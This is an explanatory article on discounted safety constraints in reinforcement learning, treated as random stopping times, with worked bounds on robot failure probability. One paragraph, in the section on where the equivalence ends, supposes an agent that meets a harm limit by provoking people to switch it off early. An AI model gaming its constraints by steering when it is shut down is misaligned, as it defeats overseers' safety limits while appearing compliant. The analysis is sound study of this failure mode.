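# Discount factors as hidden stopping probabilities in safe reinforcement learning

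## What is a discounted safety constraint?

A discounted safety constraint limits the expected total harm a system does, giving later harm less weight than earlier harm. Researchers use it in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measure of damage low. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that is often 0.99, sets the weights. Harm at step t is multiplied by γ^t.

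### The constrained Markov decision process

For example, suppose a humanoid robot has to walk without falling. At each short time step, the robot is in some *state*, which covers its joint angles, speeds, height and tilt, and its controller picks an *action*, which is a target position for every joint. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance events such as an uneven tile, a slipping foot or a sensor error. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means adjusting that rule. Each step also yields two numbers. The *reward* r_t measures how well the task is going, such as how closely the robot keeps to its target speed. The *cost* c_t measures harm, and in the simplest case it is 1 when the robot is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Researchers call the learner the *agent*, whether or not it is a robot.

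*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid trained along these lines. The policy acts 50 times a second and trains in ten-second simulated episodes. For walking, a state is safe if the robot's base is at least 0.67 metres above the ground and tilts no more than about 20 degrees sideways and 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and if the centre of pressure lies within the area the feet span.

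The mathematical model of such a loop is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the odds for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything older. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the cost and a cost limit d:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] over all policies, subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

The sums run over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, and E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. For a robot that takes 50 steps a second with γ = 0.99, harm two seconds after the start counts for 37% of its full size, and harm after ten seconds counts for 0.7%.

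This is still a standard way to state the problem. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) use the same infinite discounted sums in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, which is about learning the cost from human judgements. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) also start from this formulation in *SGPC*, and add a mechanism to stop policies from swinging back and forth across the limit during training. Mestres and colleagues, who allow for other kinds of constraint, call the discounted version "the standard constrained RL formulation".

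Discounting the safety constraint is appealing partly because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the constraint then has the same structure as the reward objective. If both use the same γ, then reward minus λ times cost is a single discounted sum, and any ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it while a second routine adjusts λ, the weight on cost. If the reward is discounted and the cost is not, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent may have to keep track of its past. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) accept this drawback in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. These are good reasons for an algorithm designer to discount the cost, but they are unrelated to how long anyone means to run the robot.

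### Three requirements that sound alike

Start the robot upright at step 0. Its first failure time, τ (tau), is the first step from 1 onwards at which it is in an unsafe state, and τ is infinite if that never happens. Someone who wants the robot "not to fall" could mean any of the following:

- a limit on expected cost, E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d;
- a limit on the probability of failing within a mission time of T steps, P(τ ≤ T) ≤ δ;
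- a limit on the probability of ever failing, P(τ < ∞) ≤ p.

Without discounting, and with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, expected cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode. This average doesn't separate how often a robot gets into trouble from how long it stays there. For example, one robot might stoop below the height limit for a single step in half of its episodes, while another falls in 1% of its episodes and then lies on the floor for 50 steps. Both average half an unsafe step per episode, but the first robot fails in 50 times as many episodes. Long spells of trouble are probably normal. Li and colleagues observe that a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon afterwards, so a few runs have very large costs.

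The probability of failing in an episode is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps in it, because every run that fails contains at least one unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues give this inequality as the usual way to limit the probability by limiting the count. If the undiscounted expected count is at most δ, the probability of failing within the episode is also at most δ. This approach is conservative, so the policy may be much safer than required.

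Mestres and colleagues work out how much discounting weakens that cap. In their scheme, each step of the episode has an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, and the constraint compares the discounted sum of unsafe steps with the discounted sum of those shares. They prove that the chance of failing in the episode is then at most δ times κ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over the steps of the episode. Without discounting, κ is 1 and the cap is δ. For their humanoid, δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. If the horizon is the whole ten-second episode of 500 steps, κ is about 30 and the cap on the failure probability is about 3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the theorem gives no assurance about the full episode at these settings. The cap is this loose because a fall at the last step counts for less than a hundredth of its undiscounted weight.

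The robot still violated its limits far less often in training than one trained on reward alone, and Mestres and colleagues say that their guarantees understate the safety they observed. They also give a correction, dividing the permitted share by κ, which here makes the constraint about thirty times stricter. They kept the discounted cost because constraining the failure probability directly tended to stall learning.

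Other recent work does not discount the cost. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add up the cost over an episode of T steps and keep the expected total below d. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead caps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps at δ, partly to cover systems in which no policy is certain to be safe. Both approaches require the designer to specify T.

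A limit on the probability of *ever* failing does not require T. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this limit for models with finitely many states and known safety dynamics. For each state, they approximate the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve. This probability is 1 for an unsafe state. For any other state, it is the average of the probabilities for the possible next states, under the action that makes this average lowest. If the probability at the starting state is above p, no policy satisfies the constraint. The probability may be small if the agent can reach states where it can stay safe forever, but it can be exactly 1 for a robot walking on rough ground.

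### Why failure becomes certain

Suppose that at every step, whatever the state and whatever the action, the robot has a chance of at least ε of failing at the next step, where ε is some fixed number above zero. It gets through the first step with probability at most 1−ε. If it does, it faces the same odds again, so it gets through two steps with probability at most (1−ε)², and through n steps with

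P(τ > n) ≤ (1−ε)^n.

The right-hand side tends to zero as n grows, however small ε is. To survive forever, the robot must survive n steps for every n, so its probability of surviving forever is zero, and P(τ < ∞) = 1. A better policy may bring the risk down towards ε, but eventual failure still has probability 1.

Even a small risk per step adds up over time. If a robot runs at 50 steps a second and has a one-in-a-million risk of falling at each step, it has an even chance of falling within four hours and about one chance in 75 of lasting a full day.

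Persistent unbounded noise is what puts a floor under the risk. Vignola and colleagues, for example, model the next state as a function of the current state and action plus a Gaussian disturbance, a random push whose size follows the bell curve. The bell curve has no upper end. The robot's safe states all lie within some bounded range, and its motors have limited force, so there is a size of push that would carry it out of that range from any safe state, against any action. Pushes of that size are fantastically rare, but their probability is above zero and does not shrink with time. That probability can serve as ε. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, treat the matter as too obvious to prove: with such noise, they write, the probability of entering an unsafe region over an unbounded horizon "is trivially 1",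 and they certify safety over a finite horizon only. (Strictly, what is certain is that the system leaves any bounded safe set. It might drift off for good without ever touching one particular unsafe spot.)

Both halves of "persistent unbounded noise" matter. If the risk faded quickly enough, the robot could survive forever. The robot's hazard is its chance of failing at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the robot has a one-in-two chance of never failing. The hazard does not have to stay above a fixed minimum at every step, since a real fall takes many time steps of a fiftieth of a second each. The argument only requires that, from any safe state, the robot has at least some fixed positive chance of falling within the next m steps. The same multiplication then works in blocks of m steps.

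No real push is infinitely strong, but a system can be certain to fail eventually even when the disturbances are bounded. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) studied a very simple model of walking, a rimless wheel with eight spokes rolling downhill from spoke to spoke. The slope under each new spoke varied at random around 8 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, and never differed from 8 degrees by more than 10. A bad enough run of slopes within those bounds could stop the wheel from any speed, so it was certain to stall eventually. They calculated that this would take about 643,600 steps on average. They call such systems *metastable*, meaning that they last a long time but eventually fail with probability one.

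Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) show in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that, when disturbances can take any value within a known bounded set, a system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, a region that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, had earlier shown that the behaviour of infinite-horizon safety problems depends on *absorbing sets*, which the system never leaves once inside. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states, without reference to the size of the noise, that the chance of staying for ever in a closed and bounded safe set is zero from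 every starting point if and only if that set contains no absorbing set.

A machine that can switch itself off in a stable posture may have such a refuge, but one that has to keep walking has a refuge only if its controller can handle the worst terrain it will meet. That is a strong assumption for legged robots outside the laboratory. *Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) cites MARLO, a robot that could walk in the laboratory but managed only a few steps outdoors before a slight incline made it fall.

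Go back, then, to the humanoid with a hazard of one in a million per step, and suppose that no policy can do better. Set p at 1%, or 50%, or 99.9%: no policy keeps the probability of ever failing below it, because that probability is 1. The discounted constraint causes no such difficulty. Charge a cost of 1 once, at the first fall. The discounted total for a run is then γ^τ, and with a constant hazard h its expected value is

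E[γ^τ] = Σ γ^t h(1−h)^(t−1) = γh / (1−γ+γh),

with the sum running from t = 1. For γ = 0.99 that is about 0.0001. Even if the robot stays down for ever and every later step costs another 1, the expected total is just under 0.01. A designer who sets d = 0.01 will find that the robot passes on either count.

So the same machine satisfies its safety constraint and is certain to fall, very likely within a day. These facts are consistent because discounting gives the same expected total as counting harm in full up to a random stop, and most falls come long after that stop. A designer could instead drop the discount and limit the long-run cost per step, but that changes what the limit measures. It remains unclear what the constraint E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d guarantees for a robot that nobody plans to switch off.

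## Why is discounting the same as stopping at a random time?

Suppose someone records the humanoid's safety cost at each step and then rolls a hundred-sided die. If the die shows a 1, they stop recording for good; otherwise they go on to the next step. The robot keeps walking either way. Over many runs, the average recorded total approaches the expected discounted cost with γ = 0.99.

Suppose we roll a 100-sided die at each step and stop counting costs once it lands on 1. The cost at step t is counted only if none of the first t rolls was a 1, which has probability 0.99^t. Counting the full cost with that probability gives the same average as always counting 0.99^t of the cost, which is what discounting does.

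For a general γ, let the chance of stopping after each step be 1−γ, and let N, the *assumed stopping time*, be the last step that counts. The count ends at step t if it continues after each of the first t rolls and stops at the next one, so P(N = t) = (1−γ)γ^t. The count reaches step t, whether or not it goes any further, with probability P(N ≥ t) = γ^t. These two probabilities are easy to confuse, and each leads to its own identity.

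### The total up to the stop, and the cost at the stop

The cumulative identity concerns the total cost from step 0 through the random stopping time N. To derive it, we write this total as an infinite sum in which each cost is multiplied by an indicator, 1(t ≤ N), equal to 1 if step t counts and 0 if it doesn't. Sums without limits run over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

E[Σ_{t≤N} c_t] = E[Σ 1(t ≤ N) c_t]

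Now exchange the sum and the expectation:

E[Σ 1(t ≤ N) c_t] = Σ E[1(t ≤ N) c_t]

This exchange is always legitimate if costs are never negative, as with a cost of 1 per unsafe step. It also works for rewards of either sign, provided that their size has a fixed upper bound, because the probabilities γ^t then keep the sum finite. The following line uses independence. The average of a product equals the product of the averages if the two factors are independent, and the die has nothing to do with what the robot does:

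Σ E[1(t ≤ N) c_t] = Σ P(N ≥ t) E[c_t] = Σ γ^t E[c_t]

A second exchange moves the expectation back outside and gives E[Σ γ^t c_t], the quantity that the constrained Markov decision process keeps below d.

Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, reaches the same result by averaging over every possible run length and then regrouping the terms by step. His final formula uses the expected cost at step t *given that the process is still running*. That condition makes no difference if the stopping time is independent of what happens during the run. Fox treats discounting as a special case of a finite horizon and remarks that people often mistake it for an infinite one.

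The endpoint identity concerns only the last entry in the book, the cost c_N at the step where the count ends. The derivation is the same, with the switch 1(N = t) in place of 1(t ≤ N):

E[c_N] = Σ E[1(N = t) c_t] = Σ P(N = t) E[c_t] = (1−γ) Σ γ^t E[c_t]

When the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, E[c_N] is the probability that the robot is in an unsafe state at the stopping time. The cumulative total is the average number of unsafe steps up to and including that time. For γ = 0.99, this average is always 100 times the probability.

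### The factor 1−γ

In a reward objective, this factor doesn't change which policy is best, because multiplying every policy's score by 0.01 leaves the policies in the same order. Some researchers include the factor in their definition of discounted reward and others leave it out.

The factor 1−γ matters in a constraint, because a constraint compares the sum with a fixed number. A limit of d on the cumulative total is a limit of (1−γ)d on the cost at the stop. With γ = 0.99, "at most one unsafe step on average before the stop" is the same requirement as "at most a 1% chance of being unsafe at the stop". If a designer wants the 1% limit and enters d = 0.01 in a program that computes the plain discounted sum, the constraint is 100 times too strict. The opposite mistake, entering d = 1 in a program that multiplies the sum by 1−γ, is worse. Every policy then satisfies the constraint, because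 a probability can't exceed 1.

The factor also matters when γ changes but d does not. One unsafe step is 1% of an average of 100 steps but 0.1% of an average of 1,000, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 at the same d cuts the tolerated share of unsafe steps to a tenth.

The factor 1−γ has caused an error in the safety literature. In Remark 1 of *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) try to show that a discounted infinite sum equals an undiscounted sum up to a random, geometrically distributed horizon T. They exchange sum and expectation and use independence, as above. Then they set the probability that t ≤ T equal to γ^t(1−γ), which is the probability of stopping at t, but the derivation needs the probability of lasting to t. As a result, the left side of their equation is the expected total reward up to T, while the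 right side is the expected reward at T alone. If the reward is 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the left side is the mean number of steps, 100, and the right side is 1.

Paternain and colleagues repeat the step as Remark 2 in a revised version. The abstract of that version opens almost word for word like that of their 2023 article in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, so the article may well contain the slip too. The slip matters little, because the remark is about the objective, and the discounted safety constraint in the 2019 version correctly divides the required safety level by 1−γ. Their theorem about how long the resulting guarantee lasts doesn't depend on the remark.

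A second claim in the 2019 version is also wrong. For tasks of fixed length, Paternain and colleagues constrain the *average* probability of being safe over the T+1 steps of an episode, and they describe this constraint as equivalent to the discounted one when T is geometric. But the identities apply to totals. Dividing by the length of each run before averaging over runs makes short runs count as much as long ones, which gives early steps more weight. With γ = 0.99, the first step gets a weight of about 0.047 instead of 0.01. The discounted constraint controls the average number of safe steps divided by the average run length, not the average share of safe steps per run.

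### An equivalent model without discounting

We can also build the die into any Markov decision process by adding a state, "stopped", which has zero cost and which the process never leaves. We multiply every original transition probability by γ and assign the remaining probability, 1−γ, to the stopped state, whatever the current state and action. We then add up the costs without discounting.

For example, suppose that an upright robot falls with probability 0.001 per step, and that a robot on the ground gets up with probability 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.99 the new transition probabilities are:

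| From | To upright | To on the ground | To stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.98901 | 0.00099 | 0.01 |
| On the ground | 0.198 | 0.792 | 0.01 |
| Stopped | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A t-step path through the original states is now γ^t times as likely as before, because each of its t transition probabilities is multiplied by γ. Under every policy, the expected cost and reward at step t are therefore γ^t times their old values. The discounted problem and the new undiscounted problem thus have the same objective and constraint, and hence the same solutions.

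In the example, with a cost of 1 for each step on the ground, a robot that starts upright has a discounted total cost of 0.474. In the new model, this is the average number of steps it spends on the ground before it reaches the stopped state. By the endpoint identity, the chance that it enters the stopped state from the ground is a hundredth of that, or 0.47%. Without the stopped state or the discount, the total would be infinite, because the robot would keep falling and getting up forever.

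*A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) calls the extra state a "cemetery state", which the agent may enter because someone cancels its contract or kills it. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call it a zero-reward absorbing terminal state. They credit the cumulative identity to Proposition 5.3.1 of Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. They also distinguish problems with a real discount, such as an interest rate or an outside risk of shutdown, from problems where the designer adds one. In the second kind, the stop doesn't correspond to anything in the problem itself.

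Random stopping has been part of the field from the start. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which two players move through a series of states and one player's gain is the other's loss. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, a later paper in *Management Science*, notes that he required play to end with probability 1. Kalogiannis (2021) explains in the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* that play ends because every state and every pair of moves has some positive probability of ending the game. If the smallest of these probabilities is s and no single payoff is larger than M, the expected total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s. With a constant stopping probability of 1−γ, this becomes the familiar bound M/(1−γ) on a discounted sum.

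Shapley's model is more general than ordinary discounting because the probability of stopping may differ between states and moves. Later writers still describe his result in terms of discounting. For example, in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) credit him with proving that such games "have a discounted value". In *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games*, Gimbert and Zielonka define a wider class of games that includes Shapley's. They give this class a stopping form and a discounted form, which they treat as equivalent.

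Altman (1998) used the same reduction for constrained Markov decision processes, listing expected discounted cost as a special case of undiscounted total cost. Some undiscounted models can also be converted into discounted ones. Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, do this for models that end by themselves. In the simplest case, the expected remaining lifetime is at most K steps from every state and under every policy. They divide the cost in each state by an upper bound on the expected remaining lifetime from that state and adjust the transition probabilities to match. The result is an ordinary discounted model, for any discount factor between 1−1/K and 1. With a discount factor of 1−1/K, the assumed stop comes after K steps on average.

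### How long is the assumed lifetime?

The count always includes step 0, so it covers N+1 steps. Its mean, 1/(1−γ), is the *assumed lifetime*, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The median is only 69 steps because a few very long counts pull up the mean. The chance of reaching step 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

The stop is also *memoryless*. However long the count has been running, the chance that it lasts at least another k steps is γ^k:

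P(N ≥ t+k | N ≥ t) = γ^(t+k) / γ^t = γ^k

A run that has already passed step 1,000 will last another 100 steps on average, just like a new one. This is probably why discounting is so easy to mistake for an infinite horizon. An agent with a fixed deadline has to know how much time is left, but when stopping is memoryless, the distribution of remaining steps never changes, so the best action in a given state needn't depend on how many steps have passed. Geometric distributions are the only distributions over whole numbers of steps with this property. Real machines usually lack it because they wear out, so an old one is more likely than a new one to stop tomorrow.

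The assumed lifetime often looks strange when converted from steps to seconds. If each step takes Δ seconds, the assumed lifetime is Δ/(1−γ) seconds. The humanoid described earlier, with 50 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, has an assumed lifetime of two seconds. Its training episodes last ten seconds, and the random stop would come after the end of an episode less than 1% of the time. A mean lifetime of one year at the same rate would be about 1.6 billion steps, so 1−γ would have to be about 6 × 10^-10. In ordinary 32-bit precision, such a γ rounds to 1.

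| Decisions | Assumed lifetime at γ = 0.99 | 1−γ for a one-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 100 hours | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| 1 per second | 100 seconds | 3.2 × 10^-8 |
| 10 per second | 10 seconds | 3.2 × 10^-9 |
| 50 per second | 2 seconds | 6.3 × 10^-10 |
| 500 per second | 0.2 seconds | 6.3 × 10^-11 |

The same γ can therefore describe a lifetime of four days or of a fifth of a second. If an engineer upgrades the humanoid's controller from 50 to 100 decisions a second and leaves γ at 0.99, the assumed lifetime falls from two seconds to one. The weight on the cost of a step two seconds after the start drops from 37% to 13%, although neither the danger nor the deployment has changed. To keep the same weights in clock time, the engineer has to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995. One second on the ground also now contains 100 unsafe steps instead of 50. Halving the cost per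 step, or doubling d, corrects for this.

Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, choose γ based on how long the process is likely to last. They call geometric discounting "a coarse model of a finite process lifetime", and object to introducing γ merely to keep an infinite sum finite. Their example is a process with one decision per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving γ^175,200 = 0.7 gives a γ of about 0.999998. They conclude that the relevant values of γ for long-lasting engineering applications are extremely close to 1.

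Their example also shows how coarse the model is. The mean lifetime at that γ is 56 years, nearly three times the 20 years the engineer had in mind. The chance of stopping within the first year is 1.8%, and a system still running in year 50 has the same chance of stopping within the following year.

### Where the equivalence ends

The two identities equate expected values, but the discounted and stopped totals can have quite different distributions. Suppose a faulty machine does one unit of harm at every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted total is exactly 100 in every run. The total up to the random stop also averages 100, but it varies from run to run and exceeds 200 about 13% of the time. A designer who wants to limit the probability of a very bad total, or the average over the worst 5% of runs, therefore gets different answers from the discounted and stopped totals. The stopping interpretation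 is valid for the constraint E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d only because that constraint limits an average.

The stopping time must also be independent of the robot's behavior; a geometric distribution alone isn't enough. Suppose a robot starts in a safe state and, at each later step, has a 1% chance of being unsafe, whatever happened before. With γ = 0.99, its expected discounted total is 0.99 unsafe steps. Now suppose an operator can foresee the first unsafe step and switches the robot off one step before it. The last step of operation has the same distribution as N, with P(N = t) = 0.01 × 0.99^t. But the true total is zero, because the operator's decision to stop depends on what the robot is about to do.

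Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions. Their examples of a suitable stop are outside events, such as a person shutting down a robot or a natural disaster causing an engine to fail. The shutdown example fits only if the person's decision doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour, but owners tend to switch off robots that keep falling over.

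If the chance of stopping depends only on the current state and action, the absorbing-state construction still works. It now multiplies the transition probabilities by α(s,a), the probability of continuing after action a in state s, instead of by γ. Feinberg and Huang describe such models as having a discount factor that depends on state and action. The weight on the cost at step t is then the product of the factors along the path so far, so it varies between runs.

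Termination can also depend on the whole past. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger in a self-driving car who puts up with a certain amount of bad driving and then takes over. Each unwelcome action adds to an accumulated cost C, which the agent doesn't observe. The probability that the passenger ends the ride at the next step is ρ(C−b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)) and b sets the passenger's initial patience. For b = 5, the probability is 0.7% at the start and 50% once C has reached 5. The current traffic situation isn't enough to predict the stop, but the traffic situation together with C is. The agent therefore learns to estimate C and treats it as part of the state, with 1−ρ(C−b) as a discount factor that falls as the passenger loses patience. (For a ride with no bad driving, the paper gives the discount factor as ρ(−b).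 By its own definition that is the chance of stopping, and the discount factor should be 1−ρ(−b).)

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game with a simulated passenger who disliked coins being collected. Their method scored 8.7 on average over five training runs, against 5.3 for a standard algorithm that ignored termination. Removing only the variable discount factor lowered their method's score to 6.9. They then replaced the simulated passenger with a model trained on 512 interruptions by five human supervisors, and the scores, in the same order, were 8.3, 4.9 and 5.9. So when stopping does depend on the agent's behaviour, the agent can do considerably better by taking that into account.

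Their agent had an incentive to stay on the road because a longer ride earned more reward. A limit on total cost can create the opposite incentive, because a deployment that ends early has less time to accumulate harm. An agent that can influence when it is stopped might meet its limit partly by provoking someone to switch it off. A constant γ rules this out for the stop it implies, because the agent's actions cannot affect when that stop occurs.

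## What does a discounted limit promise about failure, and for how long?

If the humanoid's only cost is 1 at its first fall, the constraint limits E[γ^τ], which is the *discounted failure probability*. The name comes from the assumed stopping time N, which is independent of what the robot does. With sums from t = 1,

E[γ^τ] = Σ P(τ = t) γ^t = Σ P(τ = t) P(N ≥ t) = P(τ ≤ N).

A cost limit of d = 0.01 therefore allows at most a 1% chance that the robot falls at or before the assumed stop. A fall after the stop adds nothing to the total, even if it comes only one step later.

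### Forfeited reward, forgiven harm

Neither rewards nor failures count after the assumed stop. If a robot would finish its task later than that, it gets no credit for finishing, so discounting makes a slow policy look less successful than it is. Later falls are also left out, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Underestimating success is cautious because success has to be high, but underestimating failure is not, because failure has to be low.

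In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a backup policy that steers a robot back to a small region where a simple controller can hold it indefinitely. A run receives a reward of β^k, where β is a discount factor, if the robot gets there in k steps without leaving the safe set, and zero otherwise. They prove that the expected reward is the probability that the robot arrives before it fails and no later than an independent, geometrically distributed stopping time. Discounting is cautious here because this probability can never exceed the true probability of a safe arrival.

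For example, suppose a robot always arrives safely but takes 300 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted success probability is 4.9%, so a designer who demands 90% will reject a policy that always succeeds. If a robot instead always falls at step 300, its discounted failure probability is also 4.9%, and a designer who allows 5% will accept the policy.

Discounting doesn't weaken a failure limit of exactly zero. Yun and colleagues show that, in a system without randomness, the discounted success value is positive if and only if the robot arrives safely. For failure, even with randomness, E[γ^τ] is zero if and only if the probability of ever failing is zero. Under persistent unbounded noise, though, no policy can meet a limit of zero. Yun and colleagues work with known dynamics and no noise, and their safety guarantee comes from a separate layer that corrects each action before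 the robot carries it out, not from the discounted value. When they removed this layer from a trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero.

### Two policies that pass

Two humanoids each run at 50 time steps a second, with γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01. Policy A has a constant hazard of falling, h = 0.0001 per step, so its discounted failure probability is γh/(1−γ+γh), or 0.0098. Policy B overheats a joint and falls at step 459 in every run, so its discounted failure probability is 0.99^459, or 0.0099.

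Both policies pass, and both robots are certain to fall eventually. The mean time to failure is 10,000 steps (3 minutes and 20 seconds) for policy A and 459 steps (9.2 seconds) for policy B. In ten-second episodes like those used to train the Unitree humanoid, A would fall in about 5% of episodes and B in all of them.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) warn in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cumulative cost can accept violations in every run as long as the total stays under the threshold. Their setting has a fixed length and no discount, so the violations have to be few or small. A discount gives later costs less weight, so a discounted limit can also accept more or larger violations if they happen late enough.

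The scores change a great deal with γ, although neither robot behaves any differently:

| γ | Assumed lifetime (steps) | Score of policy A | Score of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.0019 | 0.00000000006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.63 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

At γ = 0.95, B looks about 30 million times safer than A, even though it lasts less than a twentieth as long. At γ = 0.999, both scores are far above the 1% limit. At γ = 0.9999, the assumed lifetime equals A's mean time to failure, so A is about equally likely to fall before the stop or after it. As γ approaches 1, both scores approach 1, which is the true probability of ever falling.

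Penalizing every step on the ground helps less than one might expect. If the robot falls at step τ and never gets up, its discounted total is γ^τ/(1−γ), which is 100 times the discounted failure probability at γ = 0.99. A limit of 0.01 on that total is therefore 100 times stricter, and both A and B violate it. But a robot that always falls for good at step 917 satisfies it, so the stricter limit delays the permitted fall by only nine seconds.

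### The probability of failing within a mission

A designer usually wants to know the chance of failure within some mission time T. The constraint does put a cap on it. In every run that fails by step T, γ^τ is at least γ^T. Hence E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^T P(τ ≤ T), and dividing by γ^T gives

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ γ^(−T) E[γ^τ] ≤ γ^(−T) d.

The factor γ^(−T) grows exponentially. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the cap compares with the two policies as follows:

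| Mission time (steps) | Cap from the constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 300 | 20% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 400 | 56% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 458 | 99.8% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 459 | none | 4.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | none | 9.5% | 100% |

Beyond step 458 the cap is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the probability of failure. No better proof could give a useful cap there, because policy B satisfies the constraint and fails at step 459. The cap is also tight at earlier steps. A robot that falls at step 300 in 20% of its runs, and extremely late in the rest, stays just within the limit.

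To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ over T steps, the designer can set the limit to d = δγ^T. For 1% over 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of walking, that gives d = 4.3 × 10^-7. Policy B's design would have to last until step 1,459 to pass, which is beyond the 1,000 steps required, so the guarantee is sound. But the limit is far stricter than a robot with a constant hazard needs. If such a robot just achieves 1% over 1,000 steps, its discounted failure probability is about 0.001, which is 2,300 times the limit.

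For an hour of walking at 50 steps a second, the same rule gives a limit of about 10^-788, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. The practical remedy is to raise γ. At γ = 0.999, a limit of 0.0037 is enough for the 1,000-step guarantee.

### The mean time to failure

The constraint also puts a floor under the mean time to failure. The graph of γ^x curves upwards, and for any such function Jensen's inequality says that the value at the average is no greater than the average of the values. Therefore

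γ^(E[τ]) ≤ E[γ^τ] ≤ d.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln γ, which is negative, gives

E[τ] ≥ ln(1/d) / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the floor is 458.2 steps, and policy B comes within a step of it. Tightening the limit is a poor way to lengthen the robot's life, because the floor grows only with the logarithm of 1/d, so each hundredfold cut in d adds another 458 steps.

The limit's weakness is that it applies only at the start of a run. After policy B's first step, with 458 steps left, its discounted failure probability is 0.01002, which is already over the limit, and it climbs to 0.99 just before the fall. (The state has to include the joint's temperature, since that determines when the robot falls.) Policy A's discounted failure probability stays at 0.0098 however long the robot has been walking.

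Suppose the designer requires the same limit to hold from every safe state the robot can reach. By the cap above, the chance of failing within the next 97 steps is then at most 2.65% from any such state. With at most this risk in each block of 97 steps, the robot survives at least 36.7 whole blocks on average, or about 3,560 steps.

A sharper argument gives nearly three times as much. Write f for the discounted failure probability from the robot's current state, and let f be 1 once it has failed. Yun and colleagues derive a relation between successive steps for their success value, and the same reasoning works for failure: f now equals γ times the average value of f at the next step. From one step to the next, f therefore rises on average by

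f(1−γ)/γ, which is at most d(1−γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01 that is 0.000101 per step. Yet f starts at 0.01 or less and has to reach 1 by the time the robot fails. It must climb by at least 0.99, at an average rate of no more than 0.000101, so on average the climb takes at least 9,801 steps:

E[τ] ≥ γ(1−d) / (d(1−γ)).

A robot with a constant hazard of 1 in 9,801 meets this bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible. The stronger requirement rules out wear like B's.

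Stopping the climb at a fixed step T gives a cap on the failure probability as well:

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ d(1 + T(1−γ)/γ).

This cap grows in proportion to T, whereas the earlier one grew exponentially. For 1,000 steps it is 11%, and a limit of about 0.0009 lowers it to 1%. When the limit applied only at the start, it had to be 4.3 × 10^-7 to give the same guarantee.

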